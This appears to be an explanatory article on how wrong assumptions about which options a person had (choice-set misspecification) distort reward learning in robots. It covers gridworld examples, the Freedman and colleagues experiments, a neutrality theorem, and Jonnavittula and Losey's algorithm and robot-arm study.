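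In the B2 case, the robot also thinks that the person turned down u. This path crosses as much lava as p but takes half the time, so the only apparent reason to prefer p is that the person likes taking longer. Someone choosing from {p, q, u} would reject u 13% of the time if they disliked both lava and delay, but 89% of the time if they disliked lava and liked delay. By the factorisation, multiplying these by the 44% that each combination had under the correct set, and rescaling, gives probabilities of 11% and 73%. The robot still correctly infers that the person dislikes lava, because it still compares p with q. But it is now fairly sure, wrongly, that the person likes delay, when their choice gave no evidence about time.

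In the B3 case, the robot doesn't know about q, so it misses the one comparison that would have taught it something true. Instead it compares p with v and w, which both cross less lava and take less time. Choosing p over these would make sense for someone who likes lava and taking longer, so the robot gives that combination a probability of 56% and the true reward 1%.

These beliefs affect which path the robot takes when it can choose any of the five and plans with its average weights. After learning from the correct set, it takes v, the best path. After the B3 error, it takes q, the worst path, and the person gets a true reward of −9 instead of −3. After the B2 error, it rates p, v and w equally, so it may or may not take v.

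### Why B3 errors can reverse the inference

Multiplying the gradient by the true weights shows whether a choice moves the learner towards the truth or away from it:

theta* · gradient = beta × [true reward of c − average true reward over C_R]

The learner's estimate moves towards the person's true reward function if the chosen option's true reward is above the average for the learner's choice set, and away from it if the reward is below that average. The chosen option, p, has a true reward of −7. In the correct set, the average is −8, so the estimate moves towards the true function. In the B2 set, the average is also −7, so the estimate moves neither towards the true function nor away from it, becoming more accurate about lava but less accurate about time. In the B3 set, the average is −5, so the estimate moves away.

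In the extreme case, the human's choice is the worst option in C_R. Under the true reward, every other term in the denominator is then larger than the numerator, so the choice has a probability below 1/n, where n is the number of options in C_R. Under the opposite reward, the choice is the best option and has a probability above 1/n. The opposite reward therefore has a higher likelihood than the true one, whatever beta is. In the example, n is 3, and the choice has a probability of 1.6% under the true reward and 87% under the opposite reward.

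Freedman and colleagues argue that, if the person had more than one option, this can happen only in class B3. In class A, the person picks the best option in both sets. In class B2, C_R contains every option the person had, including at least one worse than the one they picked, whereas in class B3 it can leave out all of those worse options. In their example, a person must choose between two bad routes in a gridworld and takes the one with slightly less lava. When C_R contains both routes and some shorter ones, the robot still learns that lava is bad but infers that the person likes long routes. When C_R replaces the worse route with better ones, the person's route is both the longest and the most lava-covered in the set, so the robot infers that the person wants a route with as much length and lava as possible.

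Putting the worse option q back into the B3 set gives {p, q, v, w}, a class B2 error, and protects the inference only partly. The belief in (+,+) falls from 56% to 21%, and the robot now leans towards thinking that the person dislikes lava, because someone who liked it would probably have taken q. But its belief in the true reward rises only from 1% to 3%.

A choice can reverse the inference by being worse than average, even if it isn't the worst option. The coffee example is in class B2 because the robot's assumed set contains everything the user could do, plus the level path that the user couldn't manage. The user avoided the worst outcome, spilling everything, but the robot still learns the opposite of what the user wants because the extra options are so much better that they raise the average above the user's best effort. The peanut example is also in class B2, but there the shopper chose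 the worst option in the assumed set, the flashy packet, because it was the only one available. The worst inference is possible in more situations in class B3, but a large enough gap between what a person can do and what the learner thinks they can do will also reverse the inference in class B2.

### When the person could choose the best option

Errors in class A are milder because a person who makes no mistakes chooses something at least as good as anything in C_R. The true reward of that choice can't be below the average, so the learner never moves away from the truth as measured by the formula above, although it can still be wrong about how much each feature matters.

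Suppose the person picks path v. If the person chose from {v, w, p} but the robot assumes the choice set was {v, w}, the error is in class A1. If the two sets are swapped, it is in class A2.

| Set used for the inference | (−,−), the truth | (−,+) | (+,−) | (+,+) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {v, w} | 44% | 25% | 25% | 6% |
| {v, w, p} | 56% | 22% | 22% | 1% |

In the A1 case, the robot should assign the true reward a probability of 56% but assigns only 44%, because it doesn't account for the person also turning down p. In the A2 case, it should assign 44% but assigns 56%, because it wrongly assumes that the person turned down p. The person never compared v with p but would have preferred v, so the false evidence happens to raise the probability of the true reward. The robot itself takes v in both cases, so neither error makes the person worse off here.

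Assuming extra options doesn't always make a learner more confident. Suppose we replace p with a path that is almost as good as v, with 1.2 units of lava and 2.2 of time. Someone who dislikes both would often take this path, so if the learner wrongly thinks the person rejected it, that counts slightly against the truth. The belief in (−,−) then falls from 44% to 42%, and the belief in (+,+) rises from 6% to 8%. In Freedman and colleagues' gridworlds, the A1 errors were the ones that tended to make the robot overconfident, which is the reverse of what happens with p. The effect on confidence depends on which options are extra or missing as well as how many there are.

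### More data makes the learner more certain, not more accurate

With many choices, the learner adds up the gradients. At the weights that fit best, they cancel out, which means that

average features of the observed choices = average features the learner predicts over C_R

If C_R is correct and the person follows the Boltzmann rule, the true weights satisfy this condition in the long run. If C_R is wrong, the true weights usually don't satisfy it, and the learner converges to weights that do.

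In the coffee example, suppose the user has a true weight of −1 for spilling, follows the Boltzmann rule with a beta of 4, and can spill any amount between 75% and 100%. The user will then spill 85% on average. A robot that assumes a range of 0 to 100% needs a weight that makes 85% the average over that whole range. No negative weight does this, so the robot infers a weight of about +1.7.

Ziebart and colleagues note that a learner whose average features match the demonstrations performs as well as the demonstrator, whatever the true reward weights are. Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is because, when the reward is a weighted sum of features, behaviours with the same average features have the same average reward. The guarantee holds even when the choice set is wrong, as long as the features match, but it applies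 only to a robot that imitates the fitted behaviour. Such a robot will spill 85% of the coffee on average, as the user does, whereas a robot that maximises the fitted reward will tip out the whole cup.

Statisticians have studied the general problem of fitting a model when no setting of its parameters is right. A learner's belief then tends to concentrate on the parameters that minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly a model predicts data from the true source. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves a result of this kind for a very broad class of models. When C_R contains all of C_H and some extra options, the factorisation splits the divergence into two parts:

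misfit of theta = misfit within C_H − log P(choice falls in C_H | theta, C_R)

The true weights make the first part zero, because they predict the person's choices within C_H perfectly. But the second part is smaller for weights that make the extra options less attractive, so the learner settles on a compromise. Collecting more data doesn't change this compromise, because each new choice adds to both parts in the same proportion. In Jonnavittula and Losey's version of the learning rule, N demonstrations raise the denominator to the power N, so with every demonstration the learner again counts the extra options as rejected, even though the person never had them.

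Suppose the person in the five-path example picks p three times in a row. With the correct set, the robot still considers "likes delay" and "dislikes delay" equally likely, as it should. With the B2 set, it is 99.3% confident that the person dislikes lava and likes delay. With the B3 set, it is 90% confident in the exact opposite of the truth, rising to 99.99% after ten choices of p.

The learner's stated uncertainty isn't a reliable warning of this. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reviews results showing that, under some standard conditions, the width of the learner's belief matches how much its best estimate would vary between data samples if the model is right, but generally doesn't if the model is wrong. Even if the two did match under a wrong model, the width would only measure random variation around the wrong answer.

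Crawford and colleagues ran simulations to see how large these errors can be. In each simulation, 1,000 people made ten choices from up to five options, and everyone's true weight on the single feature was 2. The fitted model assumed that all five options were always available. When 10% of people were missing one option at random, the average estimate was 1.78. When half of them were missing one, it was 1.28. When 30% of people had only two options, it was 0.86. These estimates are too low because people who can't get a good option settle for a worse one, and if all five options had been available, that choice would suggest that they didn't care much about the difference.

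In another set of simulations, 10% of people were missing the option with the best feature value. The estimate was 1.65 when that option was slightly better than the next one, and 1.26 when it was much better. So the estimate depends on which option is missing, as well as how many people are missing one.

Crawford and colleagues also fitted a more flexible model that lets the weight vary from person to person, but this didn't solve the problem. When 10% of people were missing one option at random, the model estimated the average weight almost perfectly, at 1.98. But it also estimated that weights varied between people with a standard deviation of about 0.5, even though everyone in the simulation had the same weight. It had attributed the effect of the missing options to differences in people's preferences.

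### When it is safe to leave options out

Leaving options out doesn't have to cause this kind of permanent error. If C_R is a fixed subset of C_H, the factorisation implies that choices inside C_R follow the Boltzmann rule over C_R with the true weights. The learner can ignore choices outside C_R and still reach the right answer, though more slowly. In 1978, the economist Daniel McFadden used this property to estimate preferences from a small sample of options when the full set was too large to handle.

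However, it matters how the researcher picks the sample. Crawford and colleagues' survey treated any subset of the true choice set as safe. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity"*, objected that McFadden's result also requires the researcher to have been equally likely to end up with the same subset whichever of its members the person had chosen. Otherwise the subset carries information about the choice, and the formula needs a correction term for each option. Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022) agreed in *Correction for Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*. Subsets fixed in advance or drawn uniformly at random meet the condition, but subsets built around what the person chose generally don't.

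A robot that adds any missing demonstration to its assumed set can infer the wrong reward, even when every set it uses is a subset of the true one. Suppose the person can take v or w, but the robot's set contains only v. When the person takes v, the robot assumes there was no alternative and learns nothing. When the person takes w, the robot adds w to the set for that choice and concludes that the person preferred w to v. With a beta of 1 and the true weights, the person takes v 88% of the time, but the robot learns only from the other 12%. After 100 choices, about 12 of them w, it will be more than 99% sure that the person likes both lava and delay.

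The example is deliberately extreme. A person who never made mistakes would never take w, so the robot would learn nothing instead of something false. The damage can also be much smaller when the list is longer. Crawford and colleagues proposed building sets from the products each person bought at other times. Some of these sets broke McFadden's condition, but in their simulations they did not appear to perform worse than a set that met it.

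## The gridworld experiments: which errors do the most damage

The examples so far were built to show that a wrong choice set can badly mislead a robot. To find out how much damage each class of error does more generally, Freedman and colleagues generated errors at random and measured how simulated robots behaved afterwards. The typical error did no damage, but a few errors, all in class B3, did a great deal.

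### How each trial works

The robot moves around a 20-by-20 grid, starting in the top left corner. It can step straight or diagonally, so the quickest route to the goal in the bottom right corner takes 19 steps. Some squares contain lava, in amounts from 0 to 1. An episode ends when the robot reaches the goal or after 35 steps. Freedman and colleagues used four of these grids, each with a different layout of lava.

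The reward for a path depends on how much lava it crosses, how many time steps it takes and whether it reaches the goal. Every candidate reward function gives the goal a weight of 2.0, so the robot infers only the weights on lava and time. It starts by treating the candidates as equally likely, and the true reward function is among them. The simulated person dislikes both lava and delay.

For each grid, Freedman and colleagues first collected a master set of every path that would be optimal under at least one candidate reward function. This set includes some odd paths, such as one that is optimal only if lava is rewarded. They then drew C_H and C_R at random from the master set, keeping a pair only if it belonged to the class they were testing, wasn't a duplicate, and C_R contained the person's choice. They used six pairs per class on each of four grids, for 24 trials per class.

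In each trial, the person demonstrates the path in C_H with the highest true reward. The robot forms two beliefs from this one demonstration, a correct one using C_H and a misspecified one using C_R. For each belief, it averages the candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities, and works out the best behaviour under that average. The experimenters then score both behaviours by the true reward. They report two measures:

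entropy change = entropy of the correct belief − entropy of the misspecified belief

regret = true reward earned with the correct belief − true reward earned with the misspecified belief

A positive entropy change means the wrong choice set made the robot overconfident, and a positive regret means it made the robot behave worse. Both measures compare the robot with one given the correct choice set. That second robot can also be wrong about what the person wants, because it infers this from a single demonstration.

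### Results of the random trials

The table gives the regret for each class. The last column is a rough 95% interval for the true mean, calculated from the published standard deviation and the 24 trials.

| Class | Error in the assumed set | Could the person choose the best option? | Mean regret | Standard deviation | Rough interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Too few options | Yes | 0.04 | 0.49 | −0.17 to 0.25 |
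| A2 | Too many options | Yes | −0.04 | 0.49 | −0.25 to 0.17 |
| A3 | Partly different options | Yes | −0.001 | 0.60 | −0.25 to 0.25 |
| B2 | Too many options | No | 0.228 | 0.64 | −0.04 to 0.50 |
| B3 | Partly different options | No | 2.059 | 6.38 | −0.63 to 4.75 |

The median regret was 0 in every class. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a wrong choice set usually didn't shift the robot's belief far enough to change which behaviour looked best. The classes differ in mean regret because of the trials in which the best-looking behaviour did change.

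The worst B3 error caused a loss of 24.7, compared with 1.64 for the worst B2 error and 1.17 for the worst A3 error. Reaching the goal is worth 2.0. In class B3, the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants. The loss presumably builds up over many steps, because a robot that infers that the person likes lava and delay has reason to stay in the lava until its 35 steps have almost run out, and the true reward penalizes each of those steps.

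The entropy results were quite different. A1 errors made the robot overconfident, with a mean entropy change of 0.256, and A2 errors made it underconfident by the same amount. For a belief spread evenly over a set of candidates, a difference of 0.256 corresponds to 19% more candidates if the unit is bits, or 29% more if it is nats. A3 errors also tended towards overconfidence and B2 errors towards underconfidence. The middle half of the results for A1 and A3 didn't overlap with the middle half for A2 and B2.

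B3 led to the worst behaviour but had the least distinctive effect on the robot's confidence. It showed no clear tendency to raise or lower confidence, and the middle half of its results overlapped with that of every other class. A designer who watched only the robot's confidence would have had little chance of spotting the dangerous errors.

### How far to trust the averages

With 24 trials and a standard deviation of 0.49, the standard error of the mean regret in A1 and A2 is 0.10. The means of 0.04 and −0.04 are well within one standard error of zero, so these trials give no evidence that A1 errors hurt or that A2 errors help. The entropy change is much better established, because its mean of 0.256 is more than five standard errors from zero, with a standard error of 0.046.

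The A1 and A2 results also amount to one finding, because they are exact mirror images down to the last published digit, which would almost never happen with two independent random samples. The two classes presumably share the same 24 pairs of sets, with the true and assumed sets swapped. For both classes, the published table also gives a lower quartile of regret that is larger than the upper quartile, which is impossible. Swapping the two quartile columns would put the middle half of the A1 results between 0 and 0.17.

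The B2 mean of 0.228 is 1.7 standard errors above zero, so harm is likely but not certain. The B3 mean of 2.059 is nine times as large but only 1.6 standard errors above zero, because a few extreme trials dominate it. The worst trial contributes 1.03, or half of the B3 mean. The published mean, median, minimum and standard deviation imply that at least one other trial exceeded 11. The remaining 22 trials average about 0.6 at most.

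The B3 mean is therefore a poor estimate of what to expect from a B3 error. Another 24 random trials might include no disasters or five, and either result would change the mean substantially.

The pattern of disasters and the mechanism behind them are together much more convincing evidence that B3 is the dangerous class than the mean of 2.059. At least two of B3's 24 trials had a loss above 11, whereas the published figures rule out a loss above 2.4 in any trial from any other class. The count alone isn't decisive. If there were exactly two disasters among the 96 distinct trials and every class were equally prone to them, both would land in B3 about 6% of the time. But there is also an independent reason to expect them there, because B3 is the only class in which a person with more than one option can end up choosing the worst path in C_R.

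Three features of the design affect how well the results apply to other settings. The 24 trials in each class come from only four grids, so they are not fully independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the standard errors indicate. Each trial uses one demonstration, and a wrong choice set does more harm with more demonstrations because the robot becomes more confident in the same mistake. The robot also acts in the same grid where it watched the person. A wrong reward function can produce good behaviour there, particularly if it leads the robot to copy the demonstration, but still fail on a new map. The last two features suggest that the experiment understates the damage.

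The size of the effects also depends on the rationality parameter, beta. Freedman and colleagues don't report the value they used, which makes it hard to reproduce their exact figures or compare them with those from other studies.

### A person who thinks the goal is the end

Random choice sets allow a fair comparison between the classes, but people don't overlook options at random. Freedman and colleagues therefore built a fifth grid to test the bias from their map example, in which a person takes "goal" to mean the endpoint and considers only paths that finish there. The robot assumes the person considered every path that is optimal under some candidate reward function.

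In this grid, the two sets differ by a single path, which avoids the lava but doesn't end at the goal. The person would have preferred this path but doesn't think of it, so they demonstrate a long path to the goal that crosses some lava. The robot concludes that they rejected the lava-free path, and ends up with a very inaccurate belief about lava and time. The regret was 0.666, about a third of what reaching the goal is worth in the random trials. The entropy change was −0.614, so the robot was less certain than it should have been.

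This is a class B2 error, since the assumed set contains everything the person considered plus a better option. The regret of 0.666 is nearly three times the B2 average but less than one standard deviation above it, so it isn't unusual for the class. The example is more useful for showing that a small error can matter, because the robot was wrong about only one path.

Part of the damage may come from a simplification in the robot's model. Every candidate reward function fixes the goal's weight at 2.0, so the robot can't conclude that the person wants to reach the goal enough to put up with some lava, which is a natural reading of the demonstration. It can explain the person's choice only by adjusting the weights on lava and time, the ones it needed to get right. If the robot had also been unsure about the goal's weight, it might have adjusted that instead. It would still have been wrong about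 the person, but perhaps less wrong about lava.

### How a wrong set can help

Some of the random trials had negative regret, meaning that the robot did better with the wrong choice set than with the right one. The lowest value was −1.11 in class A3 and −1.00 in both B2 and B3. Nothing can beat a robot that knows the true reward function, but the baseline robot knows only the true choice set and can still draw a poor conclusion from the one path it sees.

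We can extend the five-path example to show this. A person who dislikes lava and delay picks path v, which crosses one lava square in two steps. The alternatives are w, with two lava squares and three steps, and possibly p, with three lava squares and four steps. The robot can then run an errand that it knows earns 2, but the errand requires crossing two lava squares in two steps. The true weights on lava and time are both −1, so the errand is worth 2 − 2 − 2 = −2, and the robot should stay put and earn 0.

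| Set used for the inference | Average weight on lava, and on time | Reward the robot expects from the errand | What the robot does | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {v, w} | −0.38 | 0.48 | Runs the errand | −2 |
| {v, w, p} | −0.55 | −0.20 | Stays put | 0 |

Suppose the person could choose only v or w. A robot with the correct choice set infers that they probably dislike lava and delay, but it isn't sure enough to refuse the errand. A robot that wrongly adds p to the set also counts p as a path the person rejected. As before, this false evidence happens to support the right conclusion, so the robot stays put, and the regret of its A2 error is −2 − 0 = −2.

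If people choose by the Boltzmann rule with the beta that the robot assumes, and their wants are distributed according to the robot's prior, Bayes' rule guarantees that the correct choice set does at least as well on average as any other. In the experiments, however, the simulated person always picks the best available path, while the robot allows for mistakes. This makes the robot too hesitant in its inferences even when it has the correct set. When an A2 error helps, it may do so by offsetting this hesitancy.

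### The neutrality theorem

If the two sets in the errand example are swapped, the person can choose v, w or p, but the robot assumes the only options are v and w. This is an A1 error. The person still picks v, but now the robot stays home under the correct belief and runs the errand under the misspecified one. The regret is 0 − (−2) = 2, which cancels the −2 from the A2 error.

Freedman and colleagues prove that this cancellation is general. Their theorem has two main premises:

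1. The person would pick the same option from either set.
2. Each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. If a designer might assume Y when the truth is X, the designer is equally likely to assume X when the truth is Y.

Under these premises, the expected regret from having the wrong choice set is zero.

The proof takes a few lines. Write R(C, c) for the true reward the robot earns after seeing the choice c and assuming that it came from the set C. By the first premise, the person picks the same c whether the true set is X or Y. So

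regret when the truth is X and the robot assumes Y = R(X, c) − R(Y, c)

regret when the truth is Y and the robot assumes X = R(Y, c) − R(X, c)

The second line is the negative of the first. The two situations are equally likely by the second premise, so they cancel in the average. This holds for every pair of sets and its reverse, so the expected regret is zero. The same argument applies to any measure that changes sign when you swap the sets, including entropy change.

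The only property of Boltzmann choice and Bayes' rule that the proof uses is that the robot's behaviour depends only on the set it assumes and the choice it sees. The proof would also work for a robot that drew the opposite conclusion from everything it saw. So "neutral" means only that such a robot does no worse on average with the wrong set than with the right one, and it may do badly with both.

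Errors whose regret averages zero can still harm individual people. In classes A1 and A2, the standard deviation of regret was 0.49, about a quarter of the value of reaching the goal. A designer who builds one robot for one person gets a single draw from that distribution. If that robot does badly, its owner isn't helped by another robot's gain from the reverse mistake.

### Do the premises hold?

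If the person never makes a mistake, the first premise holds throughout class A, because the best option is in both sets and the person would pick it from either. The premise fails in class B, where the person would have picked something better from the robot's set.

Swapping the sets in a class B error gives a person who can choose the best option and a robot whose set doesn't include it. The experiment leaves out these mirror images because the robot would detect the error as soon as the person picked that option. The results therefore include no helpful mirror images to offset the harm from B2 and B3 errors.

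People who make mistakes also break the first premise. With a beta of 1, the person in the errand example would pick v 88% of the time from {v, w} and 87% of the time from {v, w, p}. If they chose independently from each set, the choices would match only 78% of the time. With thousands of similar routes across a room, the choices would hardly ever match.

A robot's model can also be wrong about whether a person is trying to teach it. Some people demonstrate a task by just doing it, while others choose demonstrations that will teach the robot something. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Milli and Dragan showed that mistaking the first kind of person for the second always leads to worse performance than the reverse mistake. The errors don't cancel because the two kinds of people give different demonstrations.

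The second premise, symmetry, is harder to defend. It holds only if designers are as likely to leave options out as to add them. But designers usually assume that the person could demonstrate any feasible trajectory, a practice that Jonnavittula and Losey criticise. With this assumption they can err only by adding options, so the theorem doesn't apply.

A designer who always assumes too large a choice set makes only A2 and B2 errors. The experiment's averages for these are −0.04 and 0.228, so the errors would do net harm if more than about 15% of them were in class B2. That threshold is very rough, since both averages have standard errors of 0.1 or more. The share of B2 errors would also depend on the person, since the errors are all A2 for an expert who can demonstrate the ideal motion and all B2 for a novice who can't. Freedman and colleagues nonetheless favour assuming a large set, mainly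 because it makes B3 errors less likely, whereas Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one.

The theorem also implies that A3 errors should cancel among themselves if the random sampling was symmetric. Swapping the sets in an A3 error gives another A3 error, because the sets still partly overlap and the best option is still in both. The mean regret of −0.001 fits this very well, but the entropy results don't. Their expected value should also be zero, with overconfidence as common as underconfidence, yet the median A3 error made the robot overconfident. Either this was chance, which is quite possible with 24 trials, or the sampling tended to pair large true sets with small assumed ones. Either way, this isn't good evidence that A3 errors generally make robots overconfident.

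### The limits of random sets in toy worlds

Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that drawing choice sets at random from a master set isn't realistic. Doing so probably distorts how often disasters happen. The master set contains the favourite paths of imaginary people who love lava or delay, so a small random C_H can easily leave a lava-hating person with only terrible options, which is how the worst B3 errors start.

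People do get into such predicaments outside the simulation. Jonnavittula and Losey's joystick user, who can't carry a cup of coffee without spilling most of it, is one example. But how common these predicaments are depends on the person and the task, and a random draw from a master set provides no information about either. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what each class of error can do than about how often it will occur with real people.

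The experiments also test only demonstrations, in small grids where the robot can calculate its beliefs exactly. Demonstrations suit these experiments because the person never sees a list of options, and each option stands for itself, so the robot can't get a separate grounding wrong. Freedman and colleagues planned to test other kinds of feedback, more complex environments and choice sets based on real human biases.

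### What later researchers have tested

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the randomised trials or a comparison of all five classes in a richer setting. A CV that Freedman posted around 2024 lists the original paper but no follow-up experiment on choice sets. Freedman has since studied the related problem of how a system should choose between several human teachers.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) cites the earlier paper as evidence that reward learning is very sensitive to wrong assumptions about feedback. Its simulated teachers compare two items at a time, and the system is told which two, so it always knows the choice set. When Freedman spoke at Stanford about this work, CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024) reported that choice set misspecification still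 needed work.

The closest extension is by Jonnavittula and Losey, who gave their simulated people specific limitations instead of random choice sets. In one simulation, Lavaworld, the person steers a point towards a goal and wants to avoid lava, but can see only a short distance around the point. In another, the person guides three race cars through an obstacle course but can control only one at a time. They also ran a study with ten people and a real robot arm. This work is much closer to the realism that Freedman and colleagues wanted, but it compares ways of building C_R, not classes of error, so it can't test the ranking with B3 at the bottom. Its simulation results also contradict the entropy results for A1 and A2, since the robots that assumed too many options were the overconfident ones.

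Two other groups of simulations involve people who overlook things. In a gridworld in *Human irrationality* (2021), a person who looks no more than four steps ahead notices a reward at the bottom of the grid but not the one at the top, so they head for the bottom. A learner that assumes they saw both infers that the bottom reward can't be much worse than the top one, which may be false. Across a larger set of random environments and a driving task, the researchers compared learners that knew how a person was irrational with learners that always assumed Boltzmann choice. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann choice did far more damage than the irrationality itself.

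*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tests whether a learner can explain a person's behaviour without knowing what the person noticed. The researchers generated 100 drives by a simulated driver with limited attention, on a road with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They then gave an inverse reinforcement learning method the driver's true reward function and let it add any extra reward that helped explain the driving. The method assumed that the driver noticed everything. In the chosen scenario, the added reward wasn't enough to capture how the driver behaved. Overlooked options can therefore sometimes lead to behaviour that the learner can't explain by treating those options as disliked, which at least gives it a chance to detect that something is wrong.

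There has been more progress on the theory of wrong human models in general. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that there had been little research on the problem, even though people widely accept that the standard models are wrong, and tries to find exactly which errors each model can tolerate. According to the summary in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a learner that assumes perfect choices isn't robust to any error in its model of the person, while one that assumes Boltzmann choice can tolerate quite a range of errors.

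*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can cause a large error in the inferred reward. The fifth gridworld, where a single path caused the damage, is a mild case of this. Under some further assumptions, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. In the paper's experiments, the inferred reward consistently improved as the human model became more accurate, across several human biases and environments. Those experiments didn't vary the choice set by class, so they leave open whether the inferred reward would also consistently improve for a robot that corrects its choice set one option at a time.

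## Is it safer to assume too many options or too few?

Designers can rarely find out exactly which options a person had, so they have to risk assuming too many or too few. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of options, while Jonnavittula and Losey argue for a small one.

### The case for a large set

Freedman and colleagues draw two reasons from their gridworld trials for assuming too many options rather than too few. First, B3 errors caused by far the biggest losses, and they can occur only when the person had an option that C_R leaves out. Adding options to C_R makes this less likely. Second, a larger C_R makes A2 errors more likely, but these slightly improved the robot's behaviour on average.

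The second reason is weak, because the average improvement was only 0.04, with a standard error of 0.10. The first reason is stronger, but it fully applies only if the set includes everything the person could have done. A large set can still miss some of the person's options, and if it also contains something better than the person could manage, the error is still in class B3.

### The case for a small set

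Jonnavittula and Losey start with the joystick user whose best attempt at carrying a cup of coffee spills 75% of it. In the earlier calculation, a robot that compared this attempt only with worse ones became 73% confident that the user wanted to keep the coffee in the cup, instead of concluding that they wanted to spill it. Three such demonstrations would raise its confidence to 95%. The robot could then carry the cup level, which the user never managed to do.

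The paper supports this advice with four propositions. The first three assume that the person never makes mistakes, that C_R contains the demonstration, and that no two trajectories earn the same reward. Each candidate reward function then gives the demonstration a probability of 1 if it is the best option in C_R and 0 if it isn't, so learning consists of ruling out the candidates that give it 0.

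In the five-path example, the person dislikes both lava and delay, can choose only p or q, and picks p. As before, the first sign gives the person's attitude to lava and the second gives their attitude to delay.

| Assumed set | Candidates left on the list | What the robot concludes |
|---|---|---|
| {p}, too small | All four | Nothing |
| {p, q}, correct | (−,−) and (−,+) | The person dislikes lava |
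| {p, q, u}, too large | (−,+) | The person dislikes lava and likes delay |

Proposition 1 is about confidence, which Jonnavittula and Losey measure by comparing the robot's entropy with that of a robot that knows C_H. Every option in C_R is a test that a candidate must pass. A robot that assumes too many options therefore rules out at least as many candidates as it should and becomes overconfident, while one that assumes too few rules out no more than it should and becomes too cautious.

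Propositions 2 and 3 describe the worst cases. If the robot assumes too many options, it can rule out the true reward and become certain of a false one, as in the last row of the table. If it assumes too few, it may learn nothing, as in the first row, but it will never rule out the true reward, however many demonstrations it sees, because the best option in C_H is also the best in any subset of C_H that contains it.

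This is an advantage, but a robot that has learned nothing must still act. If it considers all four candidates equally likely, its average weights on lava and time are both zero. It then rates all five paths equally and may take q, the worst one. Learning nothing is safe only if the robot has a harmless default, such as standing still or asking for help.

### Waiting for the person to show their options

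A robot could avoid guessing by including only options that the person has already demonstrated. This set is certain to be a subset of C_H. Proposition 4 shows why Jonnavittula and Losey reject the idea. Suppose that C_H holds n options, with rewards scaled to run from 0 to 1, and that the person follows the Boltzmann rule. The chance that any one demonstration shows the worst option is then at most

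1 / (exp(beta) + n − 1)

The chance is highest when one option earns 1 and all the others earn 0.

In their example, the person can only tilt the cup or flip it over completely, and beta is 5. The chance of a flip is then 0.67% per demonstration, and the chance of at least one flip in 50 demonstrations is no more than 29%. Reaching 95% would take about 450 demonstrations. The robot has to wait longer for a flip when the teacher is more reliable. If beta were 10, reaching 95% would take about 66,000 demonstrations.

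The missing option is also the one the robot needs most. Until it sees a flipped cup to compare with the tilted one, it can't tell that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

### Building alternatives from a demonstration

Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm generates the missing alternatives itself. It starts with the demonstrations and adds variants that the person could probably have produced with less skill or effort. There are three kinds of variant:

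1. A noisy variant is the demonstrated path with a small random deformation, as if the person had nudged the joystick the wrong way.
2. A sparse variant stays close to the demonstrated path but uses less joystick input.
3. A consistent variant also stays close to the path, but with fewer and smaller changes of input from one moment to the next.

To find a sparse variant, the algorithm searches for the sequence of inputs that minimises

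[distance from the demonstrated path]² + lambda × [total size of the inputs]²

where lambda sets how much closeness to give up for simplicity. For a consistent variant, it replaces the second term with lambda times the sum of the squared changes in input. The robot then applies Bayes' rule as usual, with the demonstrations and their variants as C_R.

The comparison shows what the person's effort achieved. If simpler inputs would have tipped the cup further, the robot infers that the person was working to keep it upright. It would instead infer that they wanted to pour the coffee out if simpler inputs would have poured out less.

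The inference can go wrong when effort has side effects. Suppose someone makes many small corrections to steer around a vase, which also happen to keep their coffee cup level. The robot would infer that they care about both the vase and the coffee. Jonnavittula and Losey also acknowledge that a designer has to tune settings such as lambda, and that the right values may depend on the environment.

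### Simulations and a study with a robot arm

The researchers tested the algorithm in four simulations. Two were Lavaworld, with its short-sighted driver, and the race cars, which the person can steer only one at a time. The other two were standard control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft on the moon. In these, the simulated person could change their input only at intervals, to mimic human reaction times.

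One experiment compared four learners. The first knew the true choice set. The second used Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method, and assumed that the person could demonstrate anything. The third used only noisy variants, and the fourth used the full algorithm. Across simulated people with different values of beta, the second learner was overconfident compared with the first, while the third and fourth, which both used variants, were too cautious. The full algorithm still inferred from the flawed demonstrations what the people wanted.

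Next, ten students at Virginia Tech used a joystick with two directions of movement to teach a robot arm with seven joints. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, and the experimenters made every task impossible to demonstrate properly:

- Students had to drop rubbish into a bin behind an obstacle. The arm needed to rotate around the obstacle, but they could control only the position of its hand.
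- They had to stack a marker carefully while the experimenters added random noise to the arm's motion.
- They had to carry a cup of coffee upright, but moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

The robot that assumed the students could demonstrate anything learned to copy their flawed attempts. Noisy variants alone weren't enough to reveal what the students wanted, perhaps because random noise can improve a poor path as well as worsen it. The full algorithm estimated the true reward weights most accurately and had the lowest regret. Jonnavittula and Losey measured regret against the best possible trajectory under the true reward, whereas Freedman and colleagues measured it against a robot that knows C_H.

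Students also preferred the full algorithm, which one called "the only one I would trust". After watching what each robot had learned, they rated the full algorithm statistically significantly higher (p < 0.01) on seven-point scales for questions such as whether it had understood their goal and whether they would use it again.

This is good evidence that the algorithm helps people who can't demonstrate what they want. It is weaker evidence for small sets in general, because people couldn't perform the ideal motion in any of the tasks, so a robot that assumes everything is possible could only make B2 errors. A fairer test would include tasks that people can do well, where assuming too many options produces A2 errors. The students were also young, with an average age of 22, while the paper is mainly concerned with elderly, disabled and inexperienced users.

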